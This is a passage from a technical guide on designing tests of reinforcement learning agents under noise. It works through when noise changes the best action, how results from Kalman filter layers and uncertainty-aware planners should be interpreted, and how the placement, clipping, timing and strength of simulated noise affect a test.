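x′ = x + (1 + e)u

where e has mean 0 and variance v. The expected future cost is now P(x + u)² + Pvu². Because the noise term contains the command, noise acts as an extra charge on strong commands. The same steps as before give P² = 1 + (1 + v)P and a best gain of 1/P. With v = 1, P is 2.414 and the best gain falls to 0.414, so the agent should approach the target in smaller moves.

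The table compares the best gain with the cost of ignoring the noise and keeping the gain at 0.618.

| Standard deviation of e | Best gain | Extra cost of keeping the gain at 0.618 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.594 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.554 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.414 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.193 | unlimited |

In the last row, the cart's average squared distance from the target grows at every step if the agent ignores the noise. This growth starts when the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.5. *Anomaly Detection Under Multiplicative Noise Model Uncertainty* (2021) notes that examples of such instability are easy to find among linear systems. Gravell and Summers (2020), in *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise*, give the matrix version of the calculation, in which the best gain also depends on the noise.

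In the second row of the table, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 changes the best action, but an agent that ignores it loses only 0.1 per cent, which an ordinary experiment would not detect. At 0.15 the loss is about 17 times smaller. Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* that this pattern is general in smooth tasks without constraints, including nonlinear ones. When the noise has size σ, the best action shifts by an amount proportional to σ². Costs are nearly flat around the best action, so the loss grows with the square of the shift. The loss is therefore proportional to σ⁴, and doubling weak noise multiplies it by about 16.

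The theorem assumes that the agent sees the state and plans afresh at every step. It also assumes smooth dynamics, which a walking robot lacks because its feet strike the ground. Still, it explains why planners that ignore noise often work well, and why mild noise in a smooth task is a poor test of decisions under uncertainty. For example, *Dissociable Effects of Urgency and Evidence Accumulation during Reaching* simulated human reaching with noise that grows with the strength of the motor signal, as researchers have long suggested it does in human movement. The simulated movements were broadly similar to those with additive noise.

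Epistemic uncertainty can change the best action in the same way as proportional noise. Suppose the cart moves to x + bu + w, where b is the unknown strength of the motor, and the agent is penalized only for x². If b were known, the best command would be −x/b. Suppose b is actually 1, but the first few measurements give an estimate of 0.1. An agent that trusts this estimate commands −10x and sends the cart to −9x, nine times as far from zero on the other side. Gravell and Summers instead treat the error in the estimate as multiplicative noise. In this example, their method would give the command −b̂x/(b̂² + s²), where b̂ is the estimate and s is its standard error. With s = 0.5, the command is about −0.38x, which moves the cart closer to zero, to about 0.62x.

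Gravell and Summers simulated a similar cart 100,000 times, giving both controllers the same estimates. During roughly the first 80 steps, the 99.9th percentile of excess cost was many orders of magnitude lower for the cautious controller. The difference disappeared as the estimates improved. They caution that the benefit was less clear in some larger systems.

### Hazards, limits and attitudes to risk

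Certainty equivalence means that the best action is the same as if the agent's estimate of the state were exact. It holds when the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is additive. Adding a hazard is the most visible way to make it fail, because the cost then jumps instead of rising smoothly.

For example, suppose a robot walks past a drop. Keeping d metres from the edge adds a penalty of d, because the path gets longer, and a fall adds a penalty of 100. If the robot's sideways error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the expected penalty is d + 100·Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(−d/σ) is the probability that the error exceeds d in the direction of the drop. Without noise, the robot should walk right along the edge. The best distance is 0.35 metres at σ = 0.1 and 0.94 metres at σ = 0.3, where the expected penalty is 1.03. If the robot assumes σ = 0.1 when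 σ is actually 0.3, it keeps only 0.35 metres away, falls about one time in eight, and has an expected penalty of 12.8.

Limits on positions or commands also break the equivalence, but sometimes only in part of the task. Chuang and colleagues present an algorithm that finds states from which a planner can provably replace the noise with its average when it calculates costs. In their model of a heated building, these states covered the entire operating range, so the controller had no reason to consider the noise in its costs despite the limits. A tester who adds a limit should therefore check that good policies come close enough to it for noise to matter.

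Whether noise changes the best action also depends on the agent's goal. The cart calculation minimises the average cost, but an agent that also tries to avoid large variations in cost should adjust its actions to additive noise. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* tested for this difference in people controlling a ball at two noise levels. For the same state of the ball, a person who minimises the average cost should respond identically at both levels, while a risk-averse person should respond more strongly when there is more noise. The same design would work for artificial agents. If an agent's action changes with the noise level when the action that minimises the average cost does not, the change needs another explanation, such as risk aversion or a poorly learned policy.

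### Paying for evidence

Uncertainty also changes the best action when an agent can give up some reward to reduce that uncertainty. *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simple task of this type, called best-arm identification. Each episode has a hidden mean between −0.5 and 0.5 and a hidden noise level. At each step the agent can give up points for a noisy reading of the mean, or end the episode by declaring whether the mean is above or below zero. A correct answer earns 10 points, while a wrong answer or failing to answer within 1,000 steps loses points.

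The noise level determines how many readings the agent should buy before it guesses. Suppose the hidden mean is 0.25 and the agent averages a fixed number of readings. To get the sign right 95 per cent of the time, it needs about 11 readings if their standard deviation is 0.5, and about 173 if it is 2. An agent that always buys the same number will either buy more than it needs when noise is low or guess too early when noise is high.

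During training, the standard deviation of the readings varied between 0 and 2. Luis and colleagues also tested the agents with values between 2 and 3, which were not used in training. The agents shared one learning algorithm but differed in how they summarised past observations. One used a Kalman filter layer, which keeps a mean and a variance for each number in its internal state and gives less weight to inputs that it treats as noisy. Others used the same layer without this weighting, a standard recurrent network (GRU), a transformer, or Mamba, a newer type of sequence model. An oracle agent received the mean and standard deviation of the exact belief about the hidden mean.

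The Kalman filter agent had the highest return among the agents with memory, at both familiar and unfamiliar noise levels. It matched the oracle agent at the familiar levels but fell short of it at the unfamiliar ones. It also bought more readings than the others. Luis and colleagues then tested several agents on 625 combinations of hidden mean and noise level. The Kalman filter agent waited longer when readings were noisier and when the mean was closer to zero, much as the oracle agent did. The plain layer and Mamba adapted their waiting less, stopped earlier and were wrong more often.

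Readings carried no penalty in this last comparison, but agents still had a reason to stop taking them. Training used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward received 50 steps later was worth only about 60 per cent as much.

These results are stronger evidence than a high score would be, because the agent's behaviour changed in the direction the theory predicts across a range of conditions. They do not show that the agent calculates probabilities correctly. Its weaker results at unfamiliar noise levels suggest that what it learned was partly specific to the noise levels used in training.

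The stopping task in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, described earlier, shows that a similar design can be much less informative. The agent guesses whether a label is −1 or +1 and loses 0.05 points each time it waits. The memoryless agent averaged 0.909 points, the agent with a simple memory 0.924, and the one with explicit uncertainty statistics 0.919. When the noise was stronger than in training, they scored 0.630, 0.643 and 0.650, respectively. These differences are small, given three runs per agent and standard errors or deviations of about 0.01.

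A memoryless agent can do well in this task by waiting for one extreme reading. Even at the highest training noise, a reading of +2 makes the label +1 about 94 per cent likely. The signal is much weaker in the task by Luis and colleagues. If the hidden mean is either −0.25 or +0.25 and the standard deviation is 2, a reading of +2 makes +0.25 only 56 per cent likely, so the agent has to combine many readings. Both tasks reward waiting longer under noise, but only the second is hard to do well in without combining readings.

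### Sensor noise in nine control tasks

Luis and colleagues also compared the agents on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, adding Gaussian noise to the observations. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 in seven tasks and 0.1 in the other two. Each agent trained for a million steps, in five separate runs.

The Kalman filter was the only addition to the plain layer that significantly improved the combined score. The agent with the filter had a final score that was the best or comparable to the best in five of the nine tasks. The GRU, Mamba and transformer agents each failed to learn in some tasks, where they did barely better than a memoryless agent.

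When the researchers varied the noise level in six of the tasks, no agent was the most robust in all of them. The Kalman filter agent was the most robust in three: spinning an object with a finger, running as a cheetah-like robot, and swinging up a pendulum. The plain layer was more robust in a two-legged running task, and the transformer in two tasks that involve reaching a target. Luis and colleagues found no feature of the tasks that explained this pattern. In another comparison, with noise on both observations and actions, the filter lowered the score of a four-legged walking robot.

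Some of the filter's advantage has little to do with noise. At zero noise, the Kalman filter agent roughly matched the oracle agent, while the plain layer and the transformer did much worse in some tasks. In a separate set of memory tasks, the filter raised the average score in an easy version of Minesweeper from −0.31 to 0.82. Luis and colleagues say that this set includes tasks that do not require probabilistic filtering, and suggest that the filter's extra flexibility made learning easier. That flexibility may also explain some of the improvement in the noisy control tasks. A fairer measure of how well an agent handles noise is how much its advantage grows as noise increases, and by that measure the results vary by task.

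### What it means that the belief's variance did not help

The Kalman filter layer computes a mean and a variance at every step but passes only the mean to the policy. Luis and colleagues tried passing on the variance as well in the nine noisy control tasks, but the version with only the mean had the best combined score.

The filter still uses the variance to determine how much each new observation changes the mean. The experiment tested only whether the policy benefits from seeing the variance too, so it does not show that the agent can do without representing uncertainty.

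The null result in these tasks may have two causes. First, the sensor noise had the same strength throughout. Under constant conditions, the variance of a standard Kalman filter soon settles at a fixed value, whatever the observations are, and a constant input gives the policy no useful information. Second, if a task behaves roughly like the linear cart with a noisy sensor, even a changing variance should not affect the best action, so certainty equivalence would predict the null result. The control tasks are not linear, however, so this is only a plausible explanation.

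Luis and colleagues did not repeat this comparison in best-arm identification, where confidence clearly matters and where the oracle agent did receive a standard deviation. Even there, the policy might not need the standard deviation, because the mean of a belief can contain information about confidence. Suppose the belief about a hidden number starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and the readings average 0.5. One reading moves the belief's mean to 0.4 if the noise variance is 0.25, but it takes 16 readings if the noise variance is 4. A policy that decides once the mean reaches 0.4 will therefore wait longer under stronger noise, even if it never receives a variance as input. The Kalman filter agent may have learned something similar, though its internal numbers need not correspond to the hidden mean.

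Luis and colleagues trained the layer only to maximise return, so its variance did not have to match real errors in estimating the position of a robot's leg. A failure to benefit from this variance does not show that an accurate one would be useless. Luis and colleagues say that the variance may help in other tasks and that the question deserves further study.

A single variance can also be a poor summary of the agent's uncertainty. If a hidden ball is either far to the left or far to the right, the mean of the belief lies in the middle, where the ball isn't, and the variance doesn't show that there are two possibilities. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) therefore gives the policy an encoding of the whole belief, built from a set of weighted guesses about the state. However, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*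 (2026) points out that the history of observations contains the same information as the belief, so a recurrent network could in principle learn good control from the history without tracking the belief explicitly. Testing whether it does so in practice requires tasks in which the score depends on how well the network handles uncertainty.

### Noise that the agent can avoid

In the control tasks just described, the noise is equally strong whatever the agent does. In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) designed tasks in which the agent's choices determine how much noise it encounters. They compared two planners, PETS and their own RAZER. Both learn a set of neural networks that predict a probability distribution over the next state, and use them to simulate many possible futures for each candidate plan. PETS chooses the plan with the lowest average simulated cost.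 RAZER also penalizes predicted aleatoric uncertainty and can add a bonus for epistemic uncertainty to encourage exploration.

In BridgeMaze, a cube has to cross a lake of lava by one of three bridges. The upper bridge has walls but is the longest route. The lower bridge is shorter and has no walls. The middle bridge is the shortest, but gusts of wind blow across it. Without wind, the middle bridge is the obvious best choice, and a tester can see whether wind changes the agent's choice by watching which bridge it takes.

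Both planners used the same learned model, trained on data from all parts of the maze. PETS reached the goal in 58 per cent of 50 runs, because it sometimes tried the middle bridge and a strong gust blew it off. RAZER reached the goal in up to 96 per cent, but with a very large penalty it became so cautious that it barely moved. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from how the planners used its predictions. This is direct evidence that predicted uncertainty changed the action, which comparing agents with different models could not provide.

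When PETS gathered its own training data, however, it settled on the calm lower bridge. Vlastelica and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data about the windy one. PETS tried the windy bridge once it had a better model, so choosing the safe option once is weak evidence of caution. The tester should also vary the strength of the wind and see whether the agent's choice changes with it.

A second task uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running fast. Noise appears only when its speed exceeds 6, so the robot can avoid it by running more slowly. PETS mostly ignored the noise, sped up, lost its balance and ended up slower than RAZER, which reached higher returns sooner. The paper's main text describes the noise as random changes to the robot's actions, but the appendix describes it as random changes to the simulator's state, with a variance of 0.2. Anyone repeating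 the experiment would have to determine which description is correct first, because changes to the state can move the robot in ways its motors cannot.

The HalfCheetah planners also learned their models from scratch, using at most 45,000 steps of experience. Early in training, a large predicted spread may reflect a poor model as well as real noise, so avoiding badly modelled states could help even in a simulation without noise. Running both planners in such a simulation would show how much of RAZER's advantage depends on noise.

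In a third task, a robot arm moves a box across a table while noise disturbs its grip everywhere except near the target. RAZER slid the box along the table and lifted it only near the target, dropping it in fewer than 20 per cent of runs even under considerable noise. Both planners used noisy copies of the simulator here instead of learned models, so the result applies only to planning, not to learning a model of the noise.

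RAZER penalizes noise whether or not the noise is harmful. Vlastelica and colleagues assume that states with high aleatoric uncertainty are hard to control, which is true in their tasks because they designed the tasks that way. To find out whether an agent weighs consequences or just avoids noise, a tester could add walls to the middle bridge. The wind would still make the cube's movements unpredictable, but it could no longer cause a fall, so the shortest route would again be best. An agent that still took the detour would be reacting to the noise itself.

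An agent that passes both versions may still have learned only which actions earned more in training. To show that a belief or a predicted spread causes the response, an experiment must keep the model fixed and change only its influence on the plan, as in BridgeMaze.

### A check to run before the experiment

Before comparing agents, a tester should find out whether the optimal policy differs between the noisy and noise-free versions of the task. In small tasks, such as the cart, the tester can calculate both policies. In larger ones, the tester can train the same strong algorithm in each version until it stops improving. Running both policies in the noisy version then shows how much an agent can gain by taking the noise into account.

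The policy designed for a noise-free cart is still the best one when the noise is additive. With proportional noise of standard deviation 1, its control cost is 21 per cent higher than that of the best policy. In best-arm identification without noise, one reading reveals the answer, so the best policy takes one reading and decides. That policy is right only 55 per cent of the time when readings have a standard deviation of 2 and the hidden mean is 0.25.

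If the noise affects the sensors, the noise-free policy should receive the mean of the belief in place of the true state. Otherwise it may fail because it has no filter, and the comparison will measure state estimation instead of decisions. Trained policies may not be optimal, so equal scores may mean that both policies are poor, and a difference may arise because noise changed the learning process. In the pendulum task, Luis and colleagues found that scores did not always fall as noise increased, and suggested that noise may stop an agent from settling too early on a bad strategy.

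The gain also has to be large compared with the variation between training runs, or the experiment will not detect it. If the gain is too small, the task may still be useful for testing whether agents react to disturbances or estimate the state well. To test decisions under uncertainty, the tester should add a hazard, a limit that affects the best action, or a penalty for gathering information, and then repeat the check.

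## Adding transition noise: where it enters and how strong it is

After choosing a task, the tester has to specify more about the noise than a single number such as σ = 0.3. The same σ can produce a strong or weak disturbance, depending on where the noise enters the simulation and how long each random value lasts. If the training data record the action after noise was added, instead of the action the agent chose, the agent's model may be trained on transitions that appear deterministic.

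### Where the noise can enter

A deterministic simulator computes the next state from the current state s and the agent's command u by a fixed rule, s′ = f(s, u). The table lists five ways to make the next state random. The last column assumes that the agent sees the full state, remembers its last command and has learned the rule f.

| Noise | Formula | Real disturbance | What the agent can infer |
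|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the action | s′ = f(s, u + ε), with ε ~ N(0, σ²) | An imprecise motor | The last error, but nothing about the next |
| Random replacement of the action | s′ = f(s, ũ), where ũ is u with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random action | Lost or garbled commands | Usually, whether the last command got through |
| Random force on the body | s′ = f(s, u, F), with F ~ N(0, σ²) | Gusts, bumps | The size of the last push |
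| Random event | s′ = f(s, u) with probability 1 − p, otherwise a state drawn at random | Someone moves the robot | That the event has happened |
| Noise correlated over time | s′ = f(s, u + εₜ), with εₜ₊₁ = ρεₜ + √(1 − ρ²)·σ·ξₜ | Steady wind, a motor that warms up | Part of the next disturbance |

In the last row, ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the noise changes, and ξ is a new sample from a standard normal distribution at each step. The noise has standard deviation σ whatever ρ is.

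Action noise is easy to add because it requires no access to the physics engine. It imitates actuator noise, which *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists among the challenges for agents that learn in deterministic simulators and must then work on real robots. But it can disturb the body only in ways the motors could move it. For example, the cart-pole task in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) has a state of four numbers but only one motor. Noise on that motor reaches the pole only through the cart, whereas a random force could tilt the pole directly. Vlastelica and colleagues applied a random force to the body along one axis in one of their tasks, using a built-in setting of the physics engine MuJoCo.

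With random replacement, which STORI applies to Atari games, the simulator is equally likely to ignore any command. The chance of a replacement at the current step therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer one command to another. Possible replacements at later steps can, because they make it risky to be near a hazard. (Sticky actions are a variant in which the substitute is always the previous action.)

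Random events may affect the best policy even less. Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *MDP Playground*, provide small artificial tasks in which testers can adjust one difficulty at a time. In the discrete tasks, the environment moves to the correct next state with probability 1 − p and otherwise jumps to one of the other states at random. Let V(s) be the expected future return from state s, and let n be the number of states. An action that should lead to state s\* then has an expected future value of

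(1 − p)·V(s\*) + p/(n − 1) · (sum of V over the other states) = (1 − pn/(n − 1))·V(s\*) + C

where C is the same for every action. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, and the task never ends, the jumps therefore have the same effect on the best policy as a lower discount factor. With 8 states, as in most of Rajan and colleagues' experiments, and p = 0.02, the future counts 2.3 per cent less at each step. An agent may need to become slightly more short-sighted, but it has no reason to avoid particular places. Such jumps are a good way to interrupt an agent's plans and a poor way to test caution.

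Correlated noise is the only entry in the table that an agent can partly predict. At ρ = 0.9, an agent that has worked out the current disturbance can expect 90 per cent of it to persist at the next step. Cancelling that part removes 81 per cent of the variance and reduces the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.13. An agent that sees only the current state and has no memory cannot do this, because it needs an earlier state to work out the disturbance. Memory would not help at ρ = 0, so running the same agents at ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.9 shows whether they use their history. At ρ = 1 the disturbance stays constant for the whole episode, like the hidden wind in the earlier cart example.

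### What clipping does to the noise

Many simulated motors accept commands only between −1 and 1. If the simulator adds the noise first and then clips the result to these limits, a command of 1 can only become weaker. Half of the random values are positive and have no effect, while the other half reduce the command. With σ = 0.3, the executed action has

mean = 1 − σ/√(2π) = 0.88

standard deviation = σ·√(1/2 − 1/(2π)) = 0.175

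The noise is therefore biased, and its size depends on the policy:

| Command | Average executed action | Standard deviation | Share of steps clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.175 | 50% |

Two agents in the same test can therefore face different noise. An agent that always pushes at full power loses 12 per cent of that power on average, but the noise also makes its output vary less than a gentle agent's. If its score falls, the loss of power may be the reason. A tester can check by running the agent without noise and multiplying its commands by 0.88. If the score falls just as far, randomness contributed little to the drop.

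Clipping also undermines the argument that additive noise leaves the best action unchanged in the linear cart task, because that argument depends on the noise having a mean of zero for every command.

An agent may even be able to avoid nearly all of the noise if its policy can output numbers above 1 and the simulator clips them only after adding the noise. If the agent outputs 1.6, the noise has to be below −0.6 to make any difference, which happens in only 2.3 per cent of steps. The executed action then averages 0.997, almost full power. To prevent this, the simulator should clip the command before adding the noise, and clip again afterwards only if the real motor has a hard limit. Applying the disturbance as a force on the body also avoids the problem.

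Some researchers limit the noise itself. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (Agrawal, Aralikatti et al., 2023) trains groups of agents with normally distributed action noise that never exceeds twice its nominal standard deviation. This rules out extreme values but also reduces the actual standard deviation by 12 per cent, so a nominal 0.3 becomes 0.26.

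### How the control frequency changes the noise

The effect of action noise also depends on how long each random value lasts. Suppose the command sets the acceleration of a cart, and the simulator draws a new noise value every dt seconds. Each value ε changes the velocity by ε·dt. In T seconds there are T/dt independent values, so the variance of the velocity is

(T/dt) · σ² · dt² = σ² · dt · T

Holding each value for longer gives the errors less opportunity to cancel. The table shows the effect after one second.

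| Duration of each noise value | Standard deviation of velocity at σ = 0.3 | σ that would keep it at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.030 | 0.300 |
| 0.02 s | 0.042 | 0.212 |
| 0.04 s | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| 0.08 s | 0.085 | 0.106 |

Researchers often use action repeat, in which the simulator executes each command for several steps before asking the agent for a new one. If the program draws the noise once per command, changing the action repeat from 1 to 8 makes the disturbance 2.8 times as large. If it draws new noise at every simulator step, the disturbance stays the same. The two versions may differ only in the order of two lines of code. Step length can also vary within one paper. In their main experiments, Chua and colleagues used steps of 0.02 seconds for cart-pole and 0.01 seconds for the other tasks.

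Noise that the simulator adds directly to the state depends on step length in the opposite way. In the continuous tasks of Rajan and colleagues, a body moves towards a target, and the environment adds a Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to its state after every step. Shorter steps therefore add more random numbers per second. If the environment adds the noise to the position, the total after one second has a standard deviation of 10σ with 0.01-second steps, but only about 3.5σ with 0.08-second steps.

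Correlation also changes the total effect of the noise. With ρ = 0.9, σ = 0.3 and steps of 0.01 seconds, the velocity after one second has a standard deviation of 0.12 instead of 0.03, because successive pushes mostly go in the same direction. Comparing correlated with uncorrelated noise at equal σ therefore also means comparing a strong disturbance with a weak one. ρ must also change with the step length. A disturbance with ρ = 0.9 per 0.01 seconds has ρ = 0.9⁸ = 0.43 per 0.08 seconds.

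The frequency affects learning even without noise, so adjusting σ does not make tests at different frequencies fully comparable. Rajan and colleagues found that the best step length for an agent often differed from the default, and that tuning it improved scores by up to 100 per cent. Each frequency therefore needs its own noise-free baseline.

### Intended and executed actions

The choice of which action to record with each transition can invalidate the test. Suppose a cart moves to x′ = x + u + w, where u is the agent's command and w is motor noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The program can store either the intended action u or the executed action u + w.

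If the stored action is the command u, the next position varies around x + u, and a model has to learn that spread to predict well. If the stored action is u + w, which includes the noise, the next position is always exactly the old position plus the stored action. The model then learns a deterministic rule and correctly predicts no spread, however strong the noise is. A planner that uses this model will treat each new command as if the motor will execute it perfectly.

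The earlier example of the robot that walks past a drop, where a fall adds a penalty of 100, shows how much this can hurt performance. From data on executed positions, a model correctly learns that walking right along the edge is safe and that only going beyond it causes a fall. But an agent that then aims for the edge falls half of the time, so its expected penalty is 50 instead of the 1.03 it could achieve at σ = 0.3. A tester might conclude that the agent cannot learn about randomness, when the program had hidden the randomness from it.

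The mistake is easy to make because storing the executed action is often correct. Many agents add random numbers to their own actions during training to explore. The agent will switch this noise off later, so the model should learn what the executed action does. The tester's noise stays on, and the agent can choose only the intended action, so the program should store that action instead. A program that treats both kinds of noise the same way will store the wrong action for one of them.

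The executed action can also reach the agent during an episode. Recurrent world models such as the RSSM take the previous action as an input. If the program passes in the executed action instead of the intended command, the input includes the motor's exact error at each step, and the model can track hidden parts of the state better than the tester meant it to. This information is legitimate if a real robot would have a sensor that measures the motor's output. In that case, the tester should supply it as an observation after the step and still record the intended command as the action.

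Noise can also lower the reward directly, since many tasks penalise large motor commands. If the program calculates the penalty from the executed action, noise increases the average squared command by σ² for each motor, ignoring clipping. With six motors, σ = 0.3 and a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squares, this lowers the total reward over 1,000 steps by an average of 54 points, even if the agent moves just as well as before. Calculating the penalty from the intended action avoids this.

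Several papers state which action the agent sees. The published algorithm of Chua and colleagues stores the planner's chosen action, and they add the noise afterwards, so their models have to account for the noise. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) describes its action noise as unobservable. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (2024) explains that its noise makes the task random because the agent cannot see it.

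A paper's code may not add noise the way the paper describes. To check, a tester can reset the simulator to one saved state, issue the same command 1,000 times, and inspect the stored transitions. The next states should vary while the stored actions stay identical. If the stored actions vary too, the model has access to the noise. The spread of the next states also shows how strong the noise is after clipping and action repeat.

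### The strengths that researchers have used

Chua and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0 to 20 per cent of the action range. They tested PETS, the planner that Vlastelica and colleagues later compared with RAZER. It used five networks and simulated 20 futures for each candidate plan. Under noise, PETS performed better and more consistently than a version whose networks each predict a single outcome instead of a probability distribution.

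They also compared methods of planning with the learned models in cart-pole, with noise at 10 per cent of the range. Consistent performance generally required both an ensemble of probabilistic networks and a planner that carries the predicted uncertainty forward from step to step. But in the standard tasks without added noise, the way the planner carried uncertainty forward had made only a minor difference.

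The advantage of probabilistic networks is harder to interpret, because they also did better than single-outcome networks in most of the noise-free tasks. Chua and colleagues attribute much of the benefit there to less overfitting when data are scarce, which could also explain an advantage at a single noise level. An advantage that grew steadily with the noise would be stronger evidence that probabilistic networks handle noise better, which is a good reason to test a range of noise levels, as Chua and colleagues did.

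Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on HalfCheetah with action noise of 0.03 and 0.1. They tested Pendulum and CartPole only with observation noise, so their results do not show whether an agent that copes with action noise in one task also copes with it in another. Some scores rose when they added noise, and they attributed this to extra exploration.

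Rajan and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested DQN, Rainbow, and A3C, an agent that learns from several copies of the task at once, on their discrete tasks. Even a 2 per cent chance of a random jump clearly reduced scores during training. But when they evaluated the trained agents without noise, training with noise had lowered scores much less, and it had even improved A3C's. They suggest that A3C explores too little by itself and that the jumps took it to states it would otherwise have missed. The benefit disappeared when they also added strong noise to the reward. Random transitions also improved some scores in Atari games.

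Part of the fall in training scores may come from jumps that end episodes early, which would lower the total reward without making the policy worse. Two of the 8 states in these tasks end the episode, and a jump that replaces a move to a safe state lands in one of them with probability 2/7. At a jump probability of 2 per cent, even a perfect policy would last only 175 steps on average before a jump ended the episode. This explanation fits the finding that scores fell less in noise-free evaluations.

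*Trust the Model When It Is Confident* tested noise with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2d. It compared MBPO, which trains a policy on short sequences generated by a learned model, with M2AC, which uses the model's predictions only where they seem reliable. M2AC did significantly better throughout, while MBPO learned hardly anything in the noisy versions of Walker2d. But training lasted only 25,000 steps on HalfCheetah and 50,000 on Walker2d. The results therefore show that M2AC learns faster from a little noisy data, but not which agent would cope better with noise after full training.

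These numbers are hard to compare across papers, partly because some papers give a standard deviation and others a variance. Becker and Neumann's 0.3 in the cup task is a standard deviation. Vlastelica and colleagues use action noise with a variance of 0.3 in one task, which is a standard deviation of 0.55. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* writes its noise as N(0, 5e-3) but gives a "significantly higher noise variance of 0.2" for Pendulum. If 0.005 is also a variance, the standard deviation is 0.45 for Pendulum and 0.07 for the other tasks. If 0.005 is a standard deviation, the noise in the other tasks is 14 times weaker than 0.07.

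Percentages can also be ambiguous. For actions between −1 and 1, 20 per cent of the range is 0.4 if "range" means the distance between the limits, and 0.2 if it means the largest command. The safest description gives the standard deviation, the action limits and how long each noise value lasts.

The strength of the noise also depends on how often it occurs. *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies noise at each step with a fixed probability, from 1 to 100 per cent. Rare, strong pushes can have the same variance as weak pushes at every step. For example, the variance is 0.09 both for pushes with standard deviation 3 in 1 per cent of steps and for pushes with standard deviation 0.3 in every step. But pushes larger than 1 occur in 0.74 per cent of steps in the first case and 0.09 per cent in the second. A model that predicts a normal distribution with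 the correct variance would badly underestimate the risk from rare, strong pushes.

### Choosing a range

To imitate a particular robot, a tester can measure its noise by sending the motor the same command many times from the same starting position and recording how much the velocity varies after a fixed time. If the standard deviation after one second is 0.05, in units where a command of 1 produces an acceleration of 1, the formula above gives σ = 0.05/√dt. σ is then 0.35 if each noise value lasts 0.02 seconds and 0.18 if each lasts 0.08 seconds. Measuring the variation at two seconds as well shows whether the noise is correlated over time. The variance doubles between one and two seconds if the errors are independent, and quadruples if each trial has a constant error.

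Testing at a single noise strength isn't enough to show which agent copes better with noise. Suppose agent A scores 700 and agent B scores 600 at σ = 0.2. If A scores 900 and B scores 800 without noise, both lose 200 points to the disturbance, and A is simply the better agent. If both score 900 without noise, A does cope better with the disturbance, though not necessarily because it models uncertainty.

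It is reasonable to test agents without noise and then at strengths that double at each step, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for actions between −1 and 1. In smooth tasks, each doubling of weak noise multiplies the loss from ignoring it by about 16, so the effect can go from invisible to large within two steps. The weakest noise should barely affect any agent. At the strongest level, a strong agent that trained with the noise should still clearly outperform one that does nothing. Otherwise, the task has become impossible and all agents will look equally bad. Agrawal and colleagues look for the upper limit during training by starting without noise and raising its strength by a fixed amount whenever the agents succeed at the current level.

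Small tasks are useful for finding the range of noise strengths to test because they run quickly. A complete DQN run in MDP Playground took about 35 seconds on one core of a laptop. Rajan and colleagues also compared how scores responded to several modifications, including transition noise, in their toy tasks and in Atari and MuJoCo tasks. The rank correlation was at least 0.7 in 19 of 24 comparisons. An effect seen in a toy task therefore often has the same direction in a more complex one, but it may appear at a different noise strength.

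A curve over several noise strengths can still mislead if the runs vary a lot. In *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, tiny observation errors seemed to help on HalfCheetah, where the average return rose from 1,456 with errors in 1 per cent of steps to 2,259 with errors in every step. But the reported spread at the higher rate was ±1,091. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the averages went up and down between 791 and 1,646 with no clear trend.

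## Hiding, dropping and slowing observations

A tester can also leave the simulated physics alone and change only what the agent receives. Readings can be noisy, missing, late or less frequent. None of this creates lasting uncertainty by itself. If the motors are exact and the agent has a good model, it can look at the cart once and calculate every later position from its own commands. Hidden observations matter most when something unpredictable happens while the agent can't see, so it makes sense to add transition noise too, as Becker and Neumann did in the cup task.

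### The modifications and their settings

| Modification | Settings to report | What an agent with memory can still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Standard deviation for each channel | The state, by combining several readings |
| Removed velocities | The missing channels | The velocities, from successive positions |
| Covered part of the image | Size and position, fixed or moving | Where a hidden object went, for a while |
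| Blank frames | Probability per step | Nearly everything, if blanks are short |
| Longer gaps | Distribution of gap lengths, what fills the gap | Less and less as the gap goes on |
| Delay | Number of steps, fixed or random | The present state, from an old reading and the commands since |
| Several sensor rates | Period of each sensor, regular or irregular | Some of the slow channels, from the fast ones |

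The simulator models sensor noise by adding a random number to each reading, as in the nine tasks of Luis and colleagues. Using the same standard deviation for every channel is a poor choice when their units differ. An error of 0.1 is almost 6 degrees for a joint angle in radians, but it hardly matters for a velocity that ranges from −10 to 10. Setting the noise to a fixed fraction of each channel's normal variation avoids this problem.

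The reward should also be computed without the noise. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) defines observation noise so that the reward depends on the noisy state too. As with a penalty on executed commands, the noise can then lower the score even if the robot moves exactly as before.

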